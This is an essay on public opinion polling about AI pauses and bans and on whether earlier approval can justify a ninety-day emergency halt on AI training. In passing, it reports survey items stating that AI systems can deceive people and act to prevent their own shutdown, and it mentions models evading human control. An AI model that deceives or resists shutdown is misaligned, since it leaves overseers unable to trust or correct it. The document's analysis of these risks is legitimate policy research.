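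Dworkin's argument does little to help a government that wants to hold people to an earlier approval. It assumes that the later Margo can no longer decide for herself, and Dworkin accepted that a competent patient may revoke an advance directive. A frightened public can still hear evidence, argue and vote. Dresser would let the present public decide because it is the one affected, and Dworkin would usually have to agree because the public is still competent.

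Some competent people nevertheless want to bind themselves. The classic example, which the political theorist Jon Elster used in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatrists and patients use "Ulysses contracts" in the same way, so that a person with bipolar disorder may agree, while well, to treatment they expect to refuse during their next manic episode.

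Such contracts depend on people correctly predicting what they will want. Ulysses knew what the song would make him want and why he should distrust that wish, and the patient may have learned the same from earlier episodes. Nobody has lived through an AI emergency, and it isn't clear which temptation a public should guard against. Fear might make people demand a halt that the evidence doesn't support, or they might resist a justified halt because they would lose profits.

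A change of preference therefore doesn't show that the earlier choice was wrong. Nor does it show that the earlier choice was right. The women in the childbirth study rejected anaesthesia before and after labour, but this doesn't prove that they should have stuck to their original plan, because they could feel how bad the pain was only during labour. Van Boven and colleagues concede that the empathy gap does not show which preference is correct in end-of-life care. They add that the two possible errors differ in seriousness, because doctors can relieve the suffering that an unwanted treatment causes but cannot reverse a death.

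Advance consent is easier to interpret if we know what the person expected when they gave it. A woman who told her doctor to refuse her an injection in labour may have foreseen severe pain and expected to ask for one, or she may have expected only mild discomfort. She took her later request into account only in the first case. Pollsters could apply this to the halt by asking supporters how they expect to feel in the sixth week, and whether the government should continue the halt if they have turned against it by then. Someone who foresees their own anger and still says yes has given much firmer consent than someone who has never imagined changing their mind.

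### From one person to a public

Elster came to doubt that societies bind themselves as Ulysses did. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cited the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that people in politics try to bind only others. Elster thought this was too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier position. The halt fits Seip's description fairly well, since it would mostly bind AI companies.

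The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related difficulty in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Everyone can see that the song makes Ulysses beg for release, but a later majority that wants to drop a rule may simply disagree with the people who made it, and some citizens probably disagreed from the start. In that case, holding the public to its earlier decision lets one side of the argument win in advance.

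Overall approval can also stay the same while many individuals change their minds. If 60 percent of people approve the halt beforehand and 60 percent approve it on the day, but 20 percent of the public has switched in each direction, only 40 percent approved both times. About four million Americans also turn eighteen each year, so if the country approved the halt in a national vote in 2027 and the emergency came in 2037, some 40 million adults, roughly one in seven, would have been too young to vote on it.

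The people who write the rule must also predict how others will feel, usually by imagining themselves in the same position. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could earn $5 by dancing in front of an audience. Only 8 percent of those who received a real offer accepted, but people who imagined the offer thought that 36 percent of the others would. Averaging the guesses of many calm people would not remove this error, because they mostly err in the same direction.

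McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that the law on torture has the same problem, because officials who are not in pain define torture too narrowly. In the experiments in *What Constitutes Torture?*, people in mild pain were more likely to call an interrogation method torture, though this could also happen if people in pain exaggerate. Legislators drafting the halt in a quiet year could similarly misjudge how much disruption frightened constituents would accept, or how much protection they would demand.

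Doctors rely on a living will because they can no longer ask the patient, but a government can usually ask the public or its representatives again within weeks. Advance consent is therefore most useful in the first days of a halt, when there is no time to ask. It becomes a weaker justification with each week that the government could have sought a new decision but did not.

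## What people know and expect about sudden AI advances

People can't predict what they will want in an AI emergency without some idea of what the emergency would be. The most obvious situation for using the ninety-day halt is a capability jump, a large rise within weeks or months in what AI systems can do. Most Americans worry about AI, but pollsters have asked much less often whether they expect such a jump.

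### What people know

In 2026, 70 percent of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). They do less well when tested. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whether AI could already do each of 16 things. Of those surveyed, 24 percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got fewer. Someone guessing at random would probably get about 8 right, which was enough for the middle group.

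Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Those last two facts matter most in deciding on the halt, because a system that resists shutdown is one reason to want an emergency power.

People who scored well were more worried. Among them, 79 percent thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge tended to hold views like those of low scorers, and were more open to letting technology companies decide. This resembles Sturgis and Smith's finding that people who said they were interested in politics gave more opinions on fictitious bills. A pollster who wants informed views on the halt should therefore test people's knowledge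 rather than ask them to rate it.

### How fast people expect AI to advance

Bryson Gillette's survey defined two kinds of AI before asking people what they expected. "Expert-level" AI would work independently and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, while "superhuman" AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which presents the survey, reports that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. These figures suggest a gap of about three years between the two, although the two groups may not be the same people.

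Few people thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many AI researchers believe the transition could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Some may not have believed this, and others may not have taken it in. Either way, someone who expects years of warning could approve the halt as a remote precaution without accepting that an official might have to order one within days.

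In an earlier survey, by contrast, the median American adult expected both human-level AI and superintelligence in five years, which would leave no gap between them, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. That survey was conducted in 2023 and its questions were different, but we would also expect conflicting answers if few people had thought about how human-level AI might lead to superintelligence.

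In both 2023 and 2025, a typical answer about when superhuman AI would arrive was "within five years", so the expected date had moved two years later. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which Americans gave a 50 percent chance that such intelligence would exist by 2026, much sooner than experts forecast. People have long said that powerful AI is coming soon, so a short forecast is poor evidence that they have followed recent progress.

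AI progress has been very fast. Researchers track the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by a little over three in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. At the faster rate, task length would grow by about three-quarters during a ninety-day halt if training carried on.

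METR's figures mostly concern software, and they show a steady trend rather than a capability jump. Still, in a May 2026 poll, 51 percent said that AI was advancing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*).

Even pollsters find it hard to keep up with AI advances. On 21 November, YouGov asked in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI "will be able to" solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. In September, OpenAI had already published an AI-generated solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Only a year earlier, Bryson Gillette had listed solving old mathematical problems among the abilities of superhuman AI.

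### Fear of losing control

Large majorities say they fear losing control of AI when pollsters raise the subject. The AI Policy Institute found that 84 percent of likely voters agreed that the risk was serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addressed it. Because the statement combined two claims, a person who only wanted Congress to be careful might also have agreed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over AI smarter than them at nearly everything.

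Far fewer people mention loss of control unprompted. Eileen Yam, director of science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed a 2025 survey on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, 57 percent of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. Of these, 17 percent mentioned loss of control, or about one in ten of all adults, and 27 percent mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships. A notable share referred to the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some people may be picturing a killer robot when they agree that AI could escape control.

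Others mainly fear people who misuse AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone who mainly fears misuse could reasonably support the halt, but it would only stop the training of new models, and criminals could keep using existing ones.

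### Concern without much attention

Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned. Some of these people may be concerned about such a disaster even though they think it is unlikely. The wording and timing of a poll may also greatly affect its results. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which only 37 percent were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race.

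Answers about speed are more consistent. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February, with 16 percent not sure. But people can think AI is developing too quickly because they are concerned about data centres or job losses, without expecting a sudden advance.

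Most of Bryson Gillette's respondents were concerned about AI's long-term effects, but only about half had thought about them with any frequency. Low scorers were the least likely to have thought about these effects, yet 70 percent of them were concerned. In Pew's research, a third of adults weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam compared them to undecided voters.

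Asking people to compare AI with other dangers gives a better idea of its salience than asking about AI alone. When Rethink Priorities did this in 2023, people rarely picked AI as the greatest threat to human existence and said they worried about it only a little. Salience has probably risen since then. In June 2026, 74 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that they already ranked it highly themselves.

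In the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. New members of Congress could therefore claim that voters care about AI, but could hardly claim a mandate for a ninety-day halt.

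Voters also had no clear party to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. But supporters of the two parties had begun to differ in how worried they were. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. Freeder and colleagues' work suggests that if that gap widens, people's answers about AI will become steadier as they learn what their party thinks.

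### Steady totals and changing answers

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows one large change since 2021. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Yet Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, so polls from 2023 and 2026 alone would have shown almost no change.

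Totals like these don't show how many individuals changed their minds. To measure that, researchers need a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from a panel of 1,241 American adults interviewed in both February–March and June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years barely changed, from 42 to 39 percent. The correlation between individuals' answers to this question in the two interviews was 0.64.

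On a yes-or-no question that divided the public evenly, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that 18 percent of people changed their answer the second time. Annenberg offered five options, so the actual share was probably higher, though many of the changes may have been small.

Sceptics and their critics can both cite this result. A correlation of 0.64 is higher than most of Converse's, but Converse's interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's only about four months. Jenke and King found that 23 percent of people changed their answers within minutes, so ordinary noise could explain most of the changes. Even people's reports of how often they themselves used AI had a correlation of only 0.66. But the 0.64 figure leaves out about 12 percent of the panel. Most of them probably said they were not sure in at least one interview, which makes them the people most likely to lack an opinion.

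Opinion moved much faster on a more concrete question, with opposition to new data centres in people's own area rising from 49 to 61 percent between the two waves. Neither wave included a question about a sudden advance or loss of control, so the panel cannot show whether people have stable views about the kind of event that would trigger the halt.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Two people can also give different answers because they are thinking of different things. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided over whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. To explain the contrast, Second Raven asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*).

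Most people had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Whether they had considered society mattered more than which technology they had thought of.

| What people considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
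| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Only 36 percent of people considered society. If others began to do so and answered as that 36 percent did, opinion would be evenly divided once the share considering society reached about 87 percent.

Second Raven concluded that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. But people explained their thinking only after answering, a weakness that Zaller and Feldman's pilot shared. The replication also found far less disagreement than the original Ipsos poll (20 percent compared with 41), so it did not fully reproduce the contrast it was meant to explain.

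The technology also keeps changing. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, call AI a "varied and shifting concept" and note a lack of high-quality tracking studies. When Pew began its series in 2021, it described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Someone who was excited about those programs in 2021 and is worried about autonomous agents today may be reacting to a different technology rather than changing their mind.

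### What stays the same across surveys

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected people. One is the October 2026 Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

| Survey and question | Negative | Positive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
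| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: effect on the country | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac in March 2026, quoted by Roser: more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| Ipsos, quoted by Political Wire: bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | Not offered |

More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers offered. Between 9 and 18 percent were positive when they could choose a middle answer, compared with 34 and 42 percent when they could not. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most people called AI's impact mixed when given that option, and only 10 percent called it positive.

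Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. It reports that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October, while unfavourable views had led by nine points a month earlier. The swing may be partly chance, since it is large for a single month and Quinnipiac's figures show no matching change between March and September.

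Roser left out polls that use opt-in online panels, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels for its question on loss of control. Its 84 percent result therefore deserves less trust than the finding that Americans feel more negative than positive about AI in general, although it is much more directly relevant to the halt.

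## How question wording changes support for AI pauses and superintelligence bans

A poll's answer choices affect what people say about AI, especially when the question is whether to stop developing it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

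### One ban and two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The ban would make it "illegal for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research proved they would be safe. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build guardrails into their most advanced models, for example to stop people from using them to make bioweapons and to stop the models from evading human control. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity. The institute asked three similar questions about data centres in the respondent's own community.

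| Options offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, or mandatory standards | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation, or a temporary ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data centres without AI rules, or no new data centres | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Data centres without AI rules, or with AI guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
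| No new data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

A voter can consistently choose the ban in one question and reject it in another if the alternatives differ, just as a patient with a bad back might prefer surgery to no treatment but physiotherapy to surgery. Voters as a whole were consistent, preferring standards to the ban, the ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation. Democrats, Republicans and independents all ranked the three options in that order.

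Support for the ban fell from 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 percent when it was standards. Nonattitudes can't explain this drop, because people answering at random would split evenly in both cases. At least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. A politician who cited the 63 percent as consent to a ban would be relying mostly on people who wanted something else or were unsure.

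But a consistent majority does not show that most individuals have a settled ranking. If the same people answered all three questions, as the published results suggest, the share who preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation could be anywhere from 29 percent (63 + 66 − 100) to 63 percent.

The institute could learn more by counting circular answers, such as choosing standards over the ban, the ban over no regulation, and no regulation over standards. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so people answering at random would give one 25 percent of the time. People with a firm ranking would still do so about 11 percent of the time if they gave their preferred answer to each question 87 percent of the time, the rate that fits Jenke and King's experiments. A share close to 11 percent would suggest firm rankings with ordinary noise in the answers, while a share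 close to 25 percent would suggest that most people had no ranking at all.

The wording may also have favoured standards. The standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of control, which remind people why they might want protection, while the ban option mentions only that more research must prove the systems safe. In the published questionnaire, the winning option comes second in all six choices. The institute says it used neutral ordering, but if everyone saw the options in that order, some people may have favoured the one they read last.

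The institute also says these questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the three choices about AI systems contains no counterargument, such as delayed medicines, lost jobs or competition from China. The survey therefore shows how people rank three brief descriptions, and a list of drawbacks could change that ranking.

### What happened to the data centre ban

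Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with guardrails. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), guardrails turn majority opposition into majority support. But only 47 percent chose the regulated data centre when they could choose a ban instead. A majority chose it only when the other option was an unregulated data centre and they could not reject both.

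The institute's claim that 72 percent of Democrats would accept a regulated data centre has the same weakness. When a ban was an option, Democrats split 44 percent to 44 percent.

Support for the data centre ban fell less than support for the ban on more powerful AI, which dropped 42 points when people could choose standards instead. This may be because many people oppose data centres over noise or electricity bills, which the guardrails in the question didn't address. The institute combined guardrails on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers into one option, so we can't tell which of them persuaded people.

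### Changing the words but not the choice

Experiments from 2023 suggest that rewording a question about a pause affects support less than changing the alternatives does. That April, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, YouGov asked three versions of a question about a pause and found 58, 61 and 60 percent support. Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutrally worded question and found 51 percent support. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the two organisations used different samples.

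These results are old, and people have since seen much more capable AI. They remain useful because all four questions asked people to judge a pause without offering regulation as an alternative, and support stayed above half.

A change in the form of the question can matter more. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 percent of respondents also agreed with a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In practice this would be much like the ban, since both would stop companies from building certain systems until somebody had shown them to be safe. Yet when respondents had to choose between options, 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation, and 21 percent chose it over standards.

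Some of that difference is reasonable. The statement concerns AI smarter than humans, while the ban covers anything more powerful than today's systems, and people may think companies ought to wait without wanting a law to force them. But people also tend to agree with statements interviewers put to them, and this one was offered with no alternative. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority for oversight depends on the question.

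### Recent polls on pauses and bans

Several organisations have asked Americans about stopping advanced AI since mid-2025. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a pause that "some experts have proposed" on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. Bryson Gillette, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked about an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe.

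In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Later that month, in the survey of registered voters that Mousicos reports, Bryson Gillette also asked about companies building superintelligent AI.

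| Poll | What people judged | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban rather than no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban rather than mandatory standards | 21% |
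| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Opposition to companies building superintelligence | 58% |

Five of the six results fall between 58 and 68 percent, although the pollsters used different descriptions, samples and reasons for stopping. The exception is the question that offered mandatory standards instead. Majority support for stopping AI therefore seems to hold however the measure is described in most cases, but it may not hold when people are offered a milder measure.

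A CBS News poll in September 2026 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an Ipsos poll that March, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). A ninety-day halt would stop frontier training temporarily and slow it overall, so someone who wants to slow AI but not stop it could reasonably support or oppose it.

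Similar percentages can also hide different opinions. The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI but pause advanced AI only until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Respondents who supported only one of these measures had to accept or reject the whole bill, so the 68 percent in favour does not measure support for a pause alone.

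The definition of superintelligence may also affect support. Common Dreams describes the bill as covering programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Hardly anyone wants a machine that resists being shut down, so including this in the definition makes the ban easier to support. Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition mentioned only superior abilities, and opposition to companies' work on superintelligence was 10 points lower than support for the bill. The definition alone may not explain the gap, because opposing what companies do is different from supporting a law against it.

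### Accepting a pause and preferring it

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people rated each approach separately and could support both a pause and regulation. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause and 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37 percent must have supported both (64 + 73 − 100). This overlap may explain why a pause did almost as well as regulation, a result that seems to contradict the AI Policy Institute's survey.

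Suppose 100 people would all accept either a pause or strict standards, but 75 of them slightly prefer standards. Both measures get 100 percent support if a pollster asks about each separately, but the pause loses 75 to 25 if people have to choose. Forced choices show what people like best, but they can make a measure that everyone would accept look unpopular. The 66 percent who chose standards over the ban had not necessarily rejected the ban.

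Acceptance matters more than preference for advance consent, because people can consent to a measure that is not their favourite. To learn whether the public would accept the ninety-day halt, a government should ask about it separately, then ask which measures people would prefer to it. If a large majority accepted the halt but nearly all of them preferred standards, the government could honestly claim consent to the halt as a backup in case standards fail.

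A weakness of rating proposals separately is that people can agree to incompatible ones. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among the people who knew least about what AI can do, yet 39 percent of that group supported unrestricted development. Some of them may have agreed with both. The best-informed people were more worried than others about the risks, but a pause was not among their three most popular approaches. They preferred rules that require extensive testing before release, like those for medicines.

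Well-informed people rank a pause lower than others do, which is a reason for caution about treating support for a pause as informed consent. This does not prove that learning about AI makes people like a pause less. Well-informed people also tend to be older and more educated, and they could rank a pause lower simply because they like regulation even more.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the same survey obscures a difference in what people want by combining two answers into one figure of 64 percent. Some respondents said nobody should ever build superhuman AI, and others said developers should wait for proof that they can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette's figures show that 30 percent chose "never", which leaves about 34 percent who would allow it with that proof. Both groups support stopping now, but they would disagree once a developer produced a convincing safety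 test.

### Who sponsors the polls

Most organisations that poll people about AI pauses have an interest in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the dangers of advanced technology and organised the 2023 open letter. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" for action, and the institute has a sister organisation, the AI Policy Network.

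The progressive firm Data for Progress was testing a bill from two progressive lawmakers. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications company, benefits from the publicity its polls attract. Verasight, a survey company, paid for its own poll and has a similar commercial interest, but no obvious stake in whether governments pause AI.

Verasight's 67 percent is slightly higher than the Future of Life Institute's 64, so there is little sign that the campaigners inflated support for a pause. Sponsors have more influence over which alternatives people see and which results get publicity. The AI Policy Institute recommends neither a ban nor unregulated development, and mandatory standards were the most popular option whenever its polls offered them. An organisation could have published only the 63 percent if it favoured a ban, or only the 21 percent if it opposed one.

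To its credit, the AI Policy Institute published both figures and the full wording. It also reports that it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word in 2023 and that the results were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov (2026) also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so both sets of results could share the same errors. Comparisons between questions within one survey are safer than the exact percentages, because the same people answered each question.

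News organisations have less reason to favour a particular policy, but they usually ask about broader aims. Their polls can therefore show that people worry about keeping AI under control, but not whether people would accept a halt in development to do so.

### Adding costs and rivalry with China

A question about a pause is incomplete if it leaves out what people would lose. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports a poll of 1,700 registered voters in which 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. When the question mentioned a drawback, 57 percent wanted more government oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress".

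The two questions were about different policies, so the mention of slower progress may not fully explain the 22-point gap. Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted the government to prioritise safety even if that slowed development, so mentioning slower progress evidently does not always reduce support to 57 percent. "Slower progress" is also a vague drawback, and many people who think AI is developing too fast would consider it a benefit. A question that mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a fall in pension savings would be a harder test of support.

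In American politics, the main objection to an AI pause is competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. It also reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But people rated these aims separately, so the poll does not show which they would choose if they had to.

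Pollsters with different sympathies have drawn different lessons from questions about China. America's New Majority Project (2024), which works with Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich 360, asks whether people prefer policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. In one of its surveys, 66 percent preferred limits. The project concluded that the threat of China becoming the world leader could soften this support, though even then only a minority wanted rapid development. TIME, reporting a poll by the AI Policy Institute, emphasised that a large majority of voters doubted that the United States should race ahead to compete with China.

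Both organisations found that most people favoured some restraint, so their findings agree more than their emphasis suggests. However, "limits" could mean anything from safety tests to a complete halt. Someone who would accept tests despite competition from China might still reject a halt that gave Chinese laboratories three months to catch up.

Research on autonomous weapons shows that support for a ban can survive counterarguments that most people find convincing. The University of Maryland's CISSM, a centre for security studies, gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States could give its enemies an advantage, but 74 percent still favoured working towards a treaty.

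That is better evidence of a considered opinion than a majority from people who have heard no objections. But a treaty would bind other countries that signed it, whereas an American halt might bind only American companies. The result suggests that support for a halt would hold up better if rivals also had to stop. Voters may be divided on whether to seek such a deal, though. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted the United States to act independently (Fox News, 2026).

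The AI Policy Institute found a clearer lead for cooperation, with 55 percent in favour of shared international safety standards, 26 percent against and 19 percent not sure. Its question gave arguments for both sides, including the objection that China would continue without restrictions, which makes it a useful model for a question about the halt. To measure the effect of the China argument, however, a pollster would also need to ask a similar group the same question without it.

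### Questions about a conditional halt

All the pauses and temporary bans in these polls would begin immediately and end when some condition was met, such as proof of safety or new regulations. The ninety-day halt would instead begin when a condition was met and end ninety days later.

People could therefore support one and oppose the other. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence should never exist might support an immediate ban but consider a ninety-day halt useless. Even a perfectly worded poll on an immediate pause is a poor measure of support for the halt.

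The closest result comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), in which 80 percent of 1,690 adults supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system. This power is conditional on risk and resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act. But the result does not show how large a risk people had in mind, how long they would let the government block the system, or whether they would also let it stop other companies' training.

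The AI Policy Institute found even more support for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, with 86 percent in favour. The institute acknowledges that its question did not specify a mechanism. The switch could mean controls on the chips that run AI, a way of cutting off access to a model, or disconnecting a data centre's power. People who agreed did not say who should be able to press the switch or when.

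Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". If a government adopted this rule and measured buy-in with polls, the question wording could decide whether the ban continued. The ban might end if the question offered only superintelligence or economic decline, but continue if it also offered safer, less powerful AI.

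None of the pollsters described here tested all the main features of the ninety-day halt together: its trigger, its length and the official who would order it. They could do so by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. The basic version would describe the threshold and the ninety-day limit. Other versions would add that laboratories abroad would keep training, name a specific loss such as a delayed medicine, or replace the time limit with "until proven safe". Every group would then say whether it would prefer mandatory standards without a power to halt training.

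If support is around 60 percent, such an experiment needs about 1,500 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference. A typical survey of 1,000 people, split between two versions, can reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more. It would detect a large drop in support when people learned that foreign laboratories would continue, but it could easily miss a smaller drop that still turned a narrow majority into a minority.

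## Whether pre-crisis answers predict behaviour in a crisis

Even a well-worded poll on the ninety-day halt would record only what people say they would accept. To judge how reliable such answers are, researchers can compare what people said about epidemics, hurricanes and terrorism with what happened when one came. People can be wrong both about what they will do themselves, such as stay at home when ill, and about what they will let the government do. These need to be measured separately, because whether someone obeys a lockdown does not reliably show whether they support it.

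Since a halt would ask little of most citizens directly, it depends more on political support. Unfortunately, the better data are about obedience.

### What people promised before 2020

*Public Response to Community Mitigation Measures for Pandemic Influenza* (Blendon, Koonin and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 1,697 American adults in autumn 2006. Only 41 percent said they knew what "pandemic flu" meant, so interviewers asked everyone to imagine a severe new flu spreading rapidly, possibly in their own community. Ninety-four percent then said they would stay at home for seven to ten days if they caught it, and 85 percent said their whole household would do so if one member was ill. Ninety-two percent said they would avoid public events for a month if health officials recommended it, and 79 percent said they would postpone family occasions such as weddings and funerals under the same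 advice.

Other surveys found equally high figures. In May 2003, during the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, 93 percent of Americans told the Harvard School of Public Health they would agree to quarantine. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Understand the Importance of Social Distancing* reports that in January 2006 only 21 percent were worried about catching bird flu, but 83 percent said they would stay at home for two to three weeks after being near someone who had it.

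People promised less when the question named a drawback of complying. Only 57 percent of workers in the autumn 2006 survey said they would follow a health official's advice to stay at home if their employer told them to come in. The same share expected serious financial problems after a month away from work, and 76 percent after three months. Blendon and colleagues had more confidence in these answers than in promises to follow restrictions for several months, because people know their own jobs and savings. By that reasoning, people could better predict how they would cope with a fall in their pension savings than how they would judge an order to stop training a dangerous model.

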